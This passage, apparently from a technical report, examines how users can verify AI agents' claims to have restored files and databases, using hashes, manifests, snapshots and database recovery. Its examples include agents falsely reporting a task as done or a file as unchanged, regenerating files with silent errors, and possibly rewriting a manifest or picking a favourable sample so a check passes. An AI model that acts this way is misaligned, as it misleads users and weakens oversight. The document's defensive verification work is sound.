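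The checker reduced deletions far more than a bare notice helped the agents in SecondChance, perhaps because it named the missing feature while the agent was still working. Even so, nine runs with the checker ended without the feature, counting those with the smaller Haiku model. In six of them, the checker had reported the deletion, but the agent did not restore the feature before its session ended. In another run, the agent had emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check did not cover. A user who only confirms that every file name is back could also miss an emptied file.

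*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents clean up after harm in 50 scripted scenarios, including the recovery of lost files. People compared recordings of two attempts and chose the better one. This method suits harms that can be limited in several acceptable ways, such as a leaked document. It is a weaker test for deleted files, because people could prefer a quick and tidy attempt that left a file missing. When Li and colleagues asked people to judge written recovery plans, the judges tended to favor fast, narrowly targeted ones, even at the expense of thoroughness.

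## What it takes for a state to count as restored

In most of these repair experiments, researchers had saved the earlier state and written a program to compare it with the later one. A user checking a restoration claim also needs a saved state and a comparison program, and has to decide what counts as a match. Much of the theory comes from work on databases and networks in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The claim as an equation

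Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, define a database state as a mapping from names to values. The definition also works for files, where the name is a path and the value is the file's contents. Write *S*(*t*, *e*) for the value of item *e* at time *t*, and let *V* be the scope, meaning the set of items the claim covers. An agent that claims to have restored *V* to its state at time *t₀* is claiming that

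*S*(now, *e*) = *S*(*t₀*, *e*) for every *e* in *V*

An item that did not exist at *t₀* has the value "absent", so a leftover file inside the scope makes the claim false, just as a missing file does.

To test the equation, a checker needs a stated scope, a baseline from *t₀*, and a reading of the present state that does not rely on the agent's report.

Without a stated scope, nobody can refute the claim, because any difference could be outside it. It also matters who sets the scope. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can undo changes to their own prompts, tools and settings. The agent declares which items its change affects, but a separate program works out the affected items from snapshots and an execution trace, and rejects any declaration that omits one. In tests, the program rejected all 300 deliberately incomplete declarations and none of the 300 complete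 ones. EvoUndo also compares everything else it monitors with the earlier state, so a recovery that fixes a setting but leaves a stray file elsewhere fails.

An example in the same paper shows why a baseline is needed. An agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new state contains only the 60, and it would look the same if the old value had been 45 or if the setting had not existed. Inspecting the new state can't reveal the old one, so EvoUndo records whether the setting existed, and its value if it did, before the change. A baseline recorded after the damage would match the damaged state.

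The user also needs to read the present state directly, since otherwise they are comparing the baseline with a description of it. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues distinguish what a tool returns to the agent from the change it makes in the outside system, since the two can differ after a lost acknowledgment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) turns this distinction into a rule that a system must check an action's intended effect "without relying on the response channel".

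*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent booking flights described a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. The agent then added both flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. A user who checked only the calendar would have found real entries that appeared to confirm a booking nobody had verified.

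The agent can still run the check itself, as long as the harness shows the user the raw output rather than the agent's summary.

### Identical bytes, content or behavior

The equals sign in the equation can mean identical bytes, identical logical content, or identical behavior. Two files have identical bytes if every stored character matches, and identical logical content if they hold the same information, even if it is arranged differently. Two states have identical behavior if programs that use them produce the same results.

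The database program SQLite, for example, keeps a whole database in one file. Its VACUUM command rewrites that file to save space without changing the data, so the bytes can differ widely while every row stays the same. SQLite's developers therefore supply dbhash, which hashes a database's tables and rows and ignores the file's layout. According to SQLite's *The dbhash.exe Utility Program*, it can confirm that two databases are equivalent even if their files look quite different. A checker can also limit it to chosen tables, which is one way of setting *V*.

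SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* lists other operations that leave this hash unchanged, including a change of journal mode, the method SQLite uses to protect a write in progress. One mode lets programs read the database while another program writes to it, while in others they may have to wait or may get a "database is locked" error. If an agent restores every row but leaves the database in the wrong mode, the content matches, but the bytes differ, and so does the behavior when several programs use the database at once.

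| Restored item | Bytes | Logical content | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database rewritten by VACUUM | Different | Same | Same query results |
| Database left in another journal mode | Different | Same | Different under simultaneous use |
| Source file put back with its old date, program not rebuilt | Same | Same | Different |
| Program rewritten from memory without its comments | Different | Different | Same |

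The case in the third row can happen with Make, a common build tool that recompiles a source file only if it is newer than the compiled program. Suppose an agent breaks a source file, compiles it, and then puts the original back with its original date. The source file is now older than the compiled program, so Make doesn't recompile it, and the user keeps running the broken program even though the source file has been restored exactly.

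Comparing logical content requires rules about what to ignore, and each rule can hide a difference that matters. EvoUndo's comparison ignores file timestamps. This is sensible for most purposes, but the comparison would miss the problem with Make. *Lost in Recovery* compares behavior by replaying later actions, a method that covers only the actions somebody tries.

For documents and source code, byte-for-byte identity is usually the right standard because it requires no judgment about which differences matter. For a live database, that standard would raise constant false alarms, so comparing the contents is more useful. An agent that reports a match should say which standard it used.

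### The end-to-end argument

An agent's report of a restoration often lists steps that succeeded. It found the backup, ran the copy command and got no error. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why such a list does not establish the result. Their main example is a program that must move a file from computer A to computer B without damage:

1. A program on A reads the file from disk.
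2. It passes the file to the network software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Software on B takes the data out of the packets.
5. A program on B writes the data to disk.

The disk on A may return wrong data. The software, processor or memory may introduce an error during copying. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet. Either computer may crash partway through.

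Saltzer and colleagues propose checking the file after the transfer instead of trying to make every step more reliable, which would depend on a lot of software being correct, much of it written by other people. The program on B reads the file back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short value derived from the data), and sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The transfer counts as complete only if the two agree. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of the threats, so the final check would still be necessary.

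They also describe a failure at M.I.T., where a network verified a checksum each time data traveled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but the checksums did not protect data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over repeated transfers, the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The checks between gateways did not detect this, so the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

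A restoration can fail because the backup was already damaged, the copy command wrote to the wrong folder, or another program overwrote the file soon afterward. A final comparison with the baseline can detect all of these failures, as well as those with causes nobody thought of.

Checking individual steps is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer failures for the final check to catch. Saltzer and colleagues point out that the chance of a file arriving intact falls exponentially with its length. Likewise, if an agent restores each of 54 files correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 54 are right is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%. Checking each file as it is copied would raise that figure, but only the final comparison shows whether this particular restoration worked.

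The paper also distinguishes delivering a message from acting on it. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified senders when a message had reached its destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm that. An agent that issues a command, reads the reply and reports "I restored it" is in the sender's position, though its report sounds like the receiving application's confirmation.

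Saltzer and colleagues caution that identifying the end points takes care. For a restoration, one end is the baseline and the other is the state that the user's programs will read. If a running service keeps an old copy of a settings file in memory, comparing the file on disk with the baseline checks only an intermediate point, not the copy the service is using.

### Restoring a state or compensating for a change

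The equation has a weakness when other people have kept working since *t₀*, because returning to the old state would remove their work too. Long before AI agents, Korth and colleagues studied this problem in databases, asking how to undo a transaction (a group of operations that takes effect as a unit) when later transactions have used its results. They proposed compensation, which cancels the transaction's effects "in a semantic manner, rather than by physically restoring a prior state".

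One example is a flight with 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved. The system has rejected ten requests so far. Somebody reserves five seats by mistake, which fills the plane, so the system rejects another customer's request for three seats. The airline then cancels the mistaken reservation. The final state depends on what "undoing the mistake" means.

| Meaning of "undo" | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
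|---|---|---|
| Return every value to what it was before the mistake | 95 | 10 |
| Compensate by canceling the five seats | 95 | 11 |
| Reach the state that would exist without the mistake | 98 | 10 |

Only the first result satisfies the equation, and it erases the record of a customer who was turned away. The second result keeps that record but still leaves the customer without seats. Korth and colleagues consider this second result acceptable, although it doesn't meet their strictest standard, "soundness", which requires the third result.

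Compensation is provably sound if each compensating operation commutes with each later operation, meaning that their order makes no difference. Addition and subtraction commute, so if an agent wrongly adds 2 to a total and a colleague then adds 7, subtracting 2 gives the total that the colleague's work alone would have produced. Overwriting a value does not commute with other changes to it, so putting back the old total would also remove the colleague's 7. Similarly, putting back an old copy of a file removes every edit made since.

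### Requirements and classes for agents' actions

Waghmare and Sufi, whose work appeared in November 2026, apply these ideas to the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
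- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first of these. The authority requirement also explains how recovery could be impossible for Claude but possible for Baude, who had access to Dropbox's version history.

Waghmare and Sufi then sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. They classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

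| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The action meets the requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort, or the action affects access or availability | Ask every time | 39 |
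| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the consequence | Never act without explicit authorization | 115 |

An action with several effects takes the highest class that applies, and an unrecognized action counts as R4. The class also depends on the circumstances. A deployment can treat an edit to a private file as R1 if it first confirms that a copy has been saved, but if saving the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class.

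The counts are draft judgments, not measurements. With help from an AI system, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review covered all 31 tools that the draft had labeled R1, and only one kept that label. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who can reverse it. Even so, few tools qualified for exact restoration once a person checked the conditions.

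### Tests on files, Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures work. In the file experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a second person then edited it too. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones. They ran each combination on four versions of the text, with different character sets and line endings, and got the same results for all four.

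| Later change | Put back the whole file | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

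In another scenario, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit. The merge in the second row gave the result a user would want, but it would have failed a simple comparison with the baseline.

The Git and SQLite experiment covered six tools in 16 scenarios, with two text samples each. For Git, the researchers compared the latest commit on the branch, the staging area (the changes chosen for the next commit), the working files and any markers of an unfinished merge. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows, not the file's layout.

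Git's soft reset moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files alone. When the researchers used it to undo an ordinary commit, it restored everything they measured. When they used it to undo a commit that had completed a merge of two branches, it restored the branch, staging area and files but not the merge markers, which Git uses to record that the next commit joins two branches. Without them, a new commit would contain the combined files but no link to the other branch. If the researchers had not measured the markers, the restoration would have passed their check.

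The soft reset did worse when a colleague had committed after the agent. It moved the branch back one commit, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

In another Git test, a file had one version in the staging area and a newer one in the working folder. After the agent's tool cleared the staging area, adding the file again staged the newer version instead of the older one. The working file was intact, so a user who looked only at the folder would have seen nothing wrong.

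In SQLite, creating a table and then dropping it ordinarily restored the database. If the table used AUTOINCREMENT, a feature that numbers new rows and never reuses a number, an empty internal table called sqlite_sequence stayed behind. This leftover is usually harmless, so dropping the table is a reasonable compensation, but it doesn't restore the exact original state. If somebody had added a row to the table before it was dropped, the drop erased that row, but the database still matched the baseline.

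Changing existing rows produced the reverse problem. SQLite had already committed the agent's update when the tool returned, so a later ROLLBACK could not undo it. The researchers instead wrote the saved value back only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked when a colleague had changed a different row, although the database as a whole then differed from the baseline. When the colleague had changed the same row, the condition failed and the colleague's value stayed.

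These results suggest two separate tests after any restoration with more than one writer. The first checks whether the agent's change is gone, and the second checks whether everyone else's later changes are still there. The equation covers the first test if *V* includes only what the agent changed. The second test needs a record of the state just before the restoration began.

The experiments are small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about undoing. They used synthetic files and databases, had people's edits happen one at a time, and did not test crashes or permission changes. The 32 Git and SQLite results were the same when repeated, but they represent only 16 situations. They show that these undo procedures can fail in the ways described, but do not estimate how often that happens in real projects.

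### External effects

Some actions have consequences that no system can reverse. Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) divides actions into unprotected ones, such as writing a temporary file, which need no undoing; protected ones, such as ordinary database updates, which the system must be able to undo; and real ones, such as operating a cash dispenser, which nobody can undo.

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues make the same point in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* about computers that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. A printer cannot undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot take back the money it gave a customer. So before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from. Otherwise, it could return to a point before the payment and have no record of the money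 it paid out.

AI agents add a complication because a harness can also rewind the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that deleting the latest messages always restores an agent's earlier context, but the outside world can be only partly restored. A rewound agent may have no trace of an email it sent, so it could sincerely report that everything was restored. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each external effect to the records that led to it, so that someone who finds a bad record can trace which effects need compensating. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey provide any way to roll back.

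Comparing the state before and after can also miss an external effect. If an agent publishes a private file and removes it ten minutes later, every item in *V* may equal its earlier value even if people downloaded the file in between. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even when the sender can delete the message.

To claim restoration honestly, an agent has to report separately any effects it can't undo, such as sent emails. For example, it could report that a price list matches its 9:00 version byte for byte, that 40 customers received the wrong prices by email at 9:20, and that it has sent them a correction. The user can check the price list against the 9:00 version, but the correction only compensates for the earlier email, and some customers may already have acted on the wrong prices.

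## Checking files against content hashes

To test whether restored files match their earlier state byte for byte, a user needs a record of the earlier bytes. A full copy would work, but a content hash, a short fixed-length value computed from a file's contents, takes far less space. If the restored file's hash matches the one recorded for the original, the two files can be treated as identical. The user can make this comparison even if the original no longer exists.

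SHA-256, the usual choice today, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. It is also a cryptographic hash, meaning nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. Simple checksums lack this protection. Kim and Spafford (1993) reported in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that a workstation of the time needed 0.42 seconds to find an altered login program with the same length and 16-bit checksum as the real one.

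Tripwire was an early and widely used tool for what administrators now call file-integrity monitoring. Intruders on Unix systems often altered system files so that they could get back in, and administrators struggled to find every change. Older tools, such as crc_check, compared files with saved checksums, but an intruder could easily forge a match. Tripwire saved a hash of each file along with details such as its size, owner and permissions. On later runs, it collected this information again and reported every file that someone had added, deleted or changed. This comparison does not depend on how a change happened, so the same method works when an agent makes the changes.

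### Making and comparing a manifest

A manifest is a list of files with the facts needed to check each one. To use one on an agent's work, a user would:

1. Choose the folders to cover before the agent starts.
2. Run a program that lists every file in them and records its path, size, permissions and SHA-256 hash.
3. Save the list where the agent cannot write.
4. Run the same program on the same folders after the agent claims to have restored them.
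5. Compare the two lists by path. A path that appears only in the old list is a missing file, and one that appears only in the new list is an extra file. If a path appears in both with a different size, hash or set of permissions, the file has changed.

Ready-made tools may do only part of this check. On Linux, `sha256sum -c` compares only the files on a saved list with their recorded hashes, so it doesn't report extra files. It also ignores permissions.

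A manifest from the start of a session can't confirm that files were restored to a later state, such as the one just before the agent's mistake. In *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the harness hashed every Python file before and after each action. Such a record shows which action changed which file and provides a baseline for every point in the session.

### An example with four files

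Suppose an agent damages the three files in a project folder, then reports that it has restored everything. The table compares the two manifests, with invented hashes shortened to six digits. Permissions are in Unix notation, where 755 lets everyone run a file and 644 lets everyone read it but nobody run it.

| File | Before (size, permissions, hash) | After (size, permissions, hash) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
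| deploy.sh | 412 bytes, 755, 9f31c0 | 412 bytes, 755, 9f31c0 | Match |
| rates.py | 1,906 bytes, 644, 4be27d | 1,906 bytes, 644, c81a55 | Hash differs |
| notes.md | 2,350 bytes, 644, 07d9e4 | None | Missing |
| rates_old.py | None | 1,871 bytes, 644, e6603b | Extra |

The agent restored deploy.sh exactly. It rewrote rates.py from memory and changed a tax rate from 0.0825 to 0.0852. The file size stayed the same, so only the hash reveals the error. Comparing the paths shows that notes.md is missing and that the agent left rates_old.py behind. A file count would have shown nothing wrong, because the folder held three files both before and after.

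If the agent had re-created deploy.sh with the right text but permissions 644, the hash would still match, because it covers only the contents. The script, however, would no longer start. A private key restored with looser permissions would also keep its hash, but other users of the computer could read it. The manifest catches both mistakes only because it records permissions separately.

Small errors like the one in rates.py are common when a model regenerates a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents and then reverse the edits. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would have recovered the original. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% for similarity to the original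 after one such round trip and 80.9% after ten. The scoring ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg for 200 g, so most of the drop probably came from real errors.

Python code was an exception, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Newer models may also do better on other documents. Four models lost about 6 percentage points more when they had tools to read and write files and run code than when they had no tools. An agent that says it "reversed the edit" may therefore have left errors that a reader would miss but that comparing hashes would reveal.

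### A hash with no baseline

A hash computed after a file is damaged can't show what the file contained before. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which simulated users add requirements as the work goes on. It includes a session that shows how the lack of an earlier hash can block an otherwise careful agent. The agent had to change a program without touching a file of the user's notes. At the start, the harness had recorded only that the notes file existed and that Git was not tracking it.

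At the end, the agent found that the file was 89 bytes long and reported its permissions and SHA-256 hash. It first wrote that this record proved it had not overwritten the file. When the simulated user objected, it withdrew the claim and explained that it had no earlier hash, size or permissions to compare with. Nothing in the log suggests that the agent had touched the file, but without a hash from the start of the session, it couldn't prove that the contents were unchanged. The session ran out of turns with that requirement unmet, although the agent had used only 35 of its 80 permitted actions.

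The same agent added two extra digits to another hash while copying it into a reply, then noticed and corrected the mistake. A program should compare hashes without relying on what an agent types.

Even with a baseline, a hash can detect a loss but not repair it, because nobody can rebuild notes.md from 64 digits. If the user finds several old versions of the file in a backup or an email, though, the hash will identify the right one.

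### The chance of a false match

A wrong file would pass the check if it had the same hash as the original. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and an accidentally changed file is about equally likely to have any of them, so the chance that it matches is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷. If an agent restored 48,000 files and got every one wrong, the chance that any of them would match its original would be about 2⁻²⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a bug in the comparison program.

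Kim and Spafford tested this on 254,686 files from seven computers. The 16-bit checksums produced thousands of accidental matches, a 32-bit checksum produced a handful, and three kinds of 128-bit hash produced none. One of those three was MD5, a default in Tripwire. Researchers have since learned to create pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, so SHA-256 is safer where somebody might tamper with the files.

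### Hash trees

A manifest of 48,000 files is several megabytes long, and the user has to protect all of it. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, reduces this to a single hash. A program hashes each entry in the manifest, joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the root, is left. For 48,000 entries this takes 16 rounds, because 48,000 is between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). A change to any entry changes the root.

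The user can also check a single file against the root without the rest of the manifest. This requires the file's own entry and 16 other hashes (512 bytes), one for the neighboring branch at each level. Starting from the restored file, a program recomputes the hashes up to the top. If the result equals the saved root, the original set included that file with exactly those contents. The agent can even supply the 16 hashes, because a false one would produce a different root. Git identifies saved versions in a related way, and some audit logs use linked hashes to reveal edits to old entries.

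A proof of this kind covers only one of the 48,000 files. To check them all, the user has to hash every file and compare the new root with the old one.

### Checking only a sample

Hashing a whole project on a local disk is usually quick, but reading everything from remote storage can be slow or expensive. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, studied how a customer could use random samples to test whether a storage company still held their data. If *w* of *N* files are wrong and the user checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong file is

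C(*N* − *w*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *w*/*N*)ⁿ

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the whole. For a sample of 300 from 48,000 files, the formula gives:

| Wrong files | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 93.9% |
| 48 (0.1%) | 74.0% |
| 480 (1%) | 4.9% |

Sampling works well for detecting widespread damage, even in very large collections, because the chance of detection depends on the share of wrong files and hardly at all on their total number. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a file of 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupt. Checking 460 random blocks finds at least one corrupt block more than 99% of the time.

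Sampling is nearly useless for finding one wrong file, because the user would have to check 95% of the files to have a 95% chance of catching it. Ateniese and colleagues store the data with error-correcting codes, which can repair minor damage, so sampling only has to catch major damage. An ordinary project folder has no error-correcting codes, and a single wrong settings file could stop the program from running.

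The calculation also assumes that someone other than the agent picks the sample at random. An agent that chooses the 300 files itself could pick the ones it restored most carefully. In Ateniese and colleagues' protocol, the customer sends a new random request each time, and the server must compute its answer from the stored data. The same precaution makes sense with agents, because an agent could copy the correct hash from the manifest without reading the file.

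### Hashing a database

A useful database hash covers the rows and not the file, as SQLite's dbhash does. For other databases, a program has to write equal data in exactly the same way each time, which takes several rules:

- **Order.** Databases can return the same rows in a different order, so the program has to sort them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, sorted the rows of each table before hashing it.
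- **Format.** The program needs one way to write each number, date and empty value, or 1 and 1.0 will give different hashes.
- **Exclusions.** Some values change by themselves, such as the time of a record's last update. *Pin and Replay, or Refuse* (2026) describes a system that hashes each entry of Pfam, a database of protein families, after removing the lines that contain build dates, build commands and comments.
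- **Completeness.** A query that stops at a default number of rows leaves the rest out of the hash. The researchers behind *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) had to put a large explicit limit in the queries that they used to copy whole tables.

Liu and Lu replayed recorded agent runs in AppWorld in two ways. In four cases, the printed output and test results were the same, but the logs of database changes differed. The logs might have differed only in the order of the commands, so Liu and Lu compared row hashes. These showed that the data themselves differed, including the password reset codes.

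When a single hash covers a whole database, a mismatch shows only that something differs. Separate hashes for each table or row show which ones changed. Between two releases of Pfam, 86.6% of the entries kept the same hash, although a hash of the whole file would have changed. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, compares one SHA-256 hash per database and lists the differences if the hashes don't match. Producing that list requires a full copy of the expected data as well as its hash.

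### How benchmarks grade agents by database hash

tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, uses database hashes to grade customer-service agents. For each task, a program carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and hashes the result. It then compares this with the hash of the database that the agent left behind. The agent can take any route, as long as it ends in the same state. Some tasks also require it to have told the customer particular facts.

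The result of a hash check doesn't depend on how the conversation sounds, which is a poor guide to whether a run succeeded. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a language model to judge 660 tau-bench runs from their text. The model labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance. They point out that a successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a human as one in which the agent gave up.

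Comparing exact states can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a fault in banking tasks added in a later version, tau3-bench. The database included a log of the agent's tool calls, so an extra, harmless lookup changed the hash and turned a correct run into a failure. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.1. Hashing a live database to check a restoration could cause the same problem, because reading the data may add a log entry.

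tau2-bench allows several other checks besides comparing databases. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced it, a task can also test particular conditions, such as whether a phone has service, or look for required actions and statements in the record. The telecom tasks use only tests of particular conditions. But *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that most tasks still leave the checks on actions and communication out of the main score.

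Testing particular conditions is useful when several outcomes are acceptable, but it covers only what the test writer thought of. Xiao and Cai found an example in another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, where an agent had to leave correct password records for five users. The test counted correct records without checking whose they were, so five copies of one user's record passed. Comparing the file's hash with that of the expected file would have caught this. For a restoration, the expected state is the baseline, so a hash is usually the better main check. Separate tests can cover what the hash doesn't, such as whether a service is running.

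### State that the hash does not cover

A matching hash proves nothing about anything outside the hashed data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested hashes on snapshots of 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The hashes caught all 45 single-field changes that the researchers made to the saved data.

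However, the snapshots did not record the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers resumed from a restored snapshot, tools failed at different moments than in the original run, even though the hashes were identical. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving the position as well removed all the differences. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because the copies agreed with each other in all 24 states.

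None of this changed the final grade in any run, and few users need a restored system to repeat the same random events. Other unsaved state can matter more. Liu and Lu note that when a user logs out in AppWorld, the program adds the canceled login token to a list in memory. Someone who hashed only the database could not tell whether a restoration had preserved that list. If the list was lost, a canceled login might work again.

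### False alarms

Hashes also flag differences that don't matter. Windows programs usually end each line of text with two characters and Linux programs with one. Git can convert between them when it writes a file to disk, so a restored file may look the same in an editor but have a different hash. A second comparison that ignores line endings will show whether anything else changed.

Compiled programs, caches and logs change whenever someone runs the software, even if the agent restored every source file correctly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unrequested changes by coding agents, excludes cache files when it looks for files that agents created or updated. It also used manual inspection for text files, because running the code could alter them by accident.

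Kim and Spafford warn that a long report full of harmless changes makes an important one easy to miss. They prefer to decide in advance which changes to report for each file. For example, Tripwire can allow a log file to grow but report it if it shrinks. Leaving out too much is risky, though. The harness in *Before the First Edit?* hashed only Python files, which suited that study, but a manifest with the same limit would not show that an agent had damaged a settings file.

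A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. Administrators using Tripwire found intruders, but also unannounced updates by colleagues and at least one failing disk. If the user or another program edits files while the agent is working, a check against the manifest will flag those changes along with the agent's.

### Protecting the manifest

The check can't be trusted if the agent can rewrite the manifest, which it might do without intending to deceive. An agent asked to fix a failing integrity check might generate a new manifest from the damaged files, and every file would then match. Kim and Spafford recommend keeping the manifest on read-only media or on a separate server with tightly controlled access. With a hash tree, only the root hash needs this protection, and it is short enough to write on paper.

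The program that computes the hashes needs protection too. Kim and Spafford built Tripwire to work without other utilities, because an intruder could have replaced them. An agent with control of a computer could change the hashing command or the folder it reads, so it is safer to run the check from an account or machine the agent can't alter.

The manifest must be updated when the agent makes legitimate changes to files. Administrators told Kim and Spafford that updating the list was among Tripwire's most important features, because files changed for many unforeseen reasons. Tripwire can prompt the user about each changed file before it accepts the new version, and Kim and Spafford advise against automating this review too much. Users should also keep older manifests, since the agent may later claim to have restored any of those versions.

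## Snapshots, checkpoints and backups

A snapshot is a saved copy of a state at one moment. A user can compare the present files with it and copy back any that differ, whereas a hash can only be used to check files. Most coding tools now take snapshots automatically, but several miss changes made by shell commands, through which agents do most of their damage.

### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

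Copying a whole disk before every command would be slow, so many systems use a method called copy-on-write. A filesystem stores the contents of files in blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which file. To take a snapshot, it saves a copy of the table but doesn't copy the files' contents. When a program later changes a block, the filesystem writes the new version to free space and updates only the current table, so the snapshot's table still points to the old block. If an agent overwrites 3 blocks of a 1,000-block file, the disk stores 1,003 blocks for the two versions, and both are complete.

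The method suits agents because they change little data at a time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that agents repairing code changed about 0.005% of the stored file data in an average step.

A snapshot of this kind shares most of its blocks with the live files, so it is not a second copy. A failing disk, or an agent with permission to delete snapshots, can destroy both. A backup is a separate copy, preferably on another machine and under an account the agent can't use.

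### Restoring a database to a point in time

A busy database changes too often for frequent full copies, so administrators combine an occasional copy with a log. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, writes every change to a log before it alters the data files. Suppose the last full copy, the base copy, dates from midnight on Sunday, and an agent deletes a table at 14:06 on Wednesday. An administrator would then:

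1. Load the base copy on a separate server.
2. Replay the log in order, which repeats every change since Sunday.
3. Stop at 14:05:59, just before the deletion.
4. Discard any transaction that had not finished by then.

This restores the database as it stood at that second, even though nobody took a snapshot then. The method needs an unbroken log, because replay can't continue past a missing stretch. It also needs the right stopping time, because replaying even a minute too far would repeat the deletion.

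Putting the recovered database into service would erase every order customers placed after 14:05:59. The administrator can instead leave the live database running and copy only the deleted table into it, then check the repair by comparing the two databases row by row.

### One snapshot in two roles

If a snapshot left out a file, restoring from it won't bring the file back, and checking the restored files against the same snapshot won't show that anything is missing. A manifest that a different program made at the same time as the snapshot would reveal the missing file.

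The snapshot must also come from the right moment. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check as checkpoint B. If a tool call then crashes, a system that restores the newest checkpoint restores B instead of A. Comparing the restored document with B won't reveal the mistake, because the two match exactly, and neither will the finished document if the agent later repairs it. An agent that says it "restored the last checkpoint" should therefore name the checkpoint and say when it was saved.

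### What coding tools save

A checkpoint is a snapshot that an agent tool takes automatically. The vendors' documentation describes quite different coverage.

| Tool | When it saves | What a restore covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools | Most changes by shell commands and subagents, and linked files |
| Cursor | Automatically, as the agent works | The agent's changes to local code | The user's own edits |
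| Gemini CLI | When the user approves a file-changing tool | All project files | Files outside the project |
| Replit | When its agent creates a checkpoint | The app, and the development database if selected | The production database |

Anthropic states that Claude Code's checkpoints do not track files changed by shell commands. If an agent deletes notes.md with `rm` and then changes main.py with its editing tool, rewinding brings back the old main.py but not notes.md, so "I rewound the code" is true only of main.py. If the agent had only run `rm`, the rewind menu would have no option to restore code, and a user could wrongly conclude that no files had changed.

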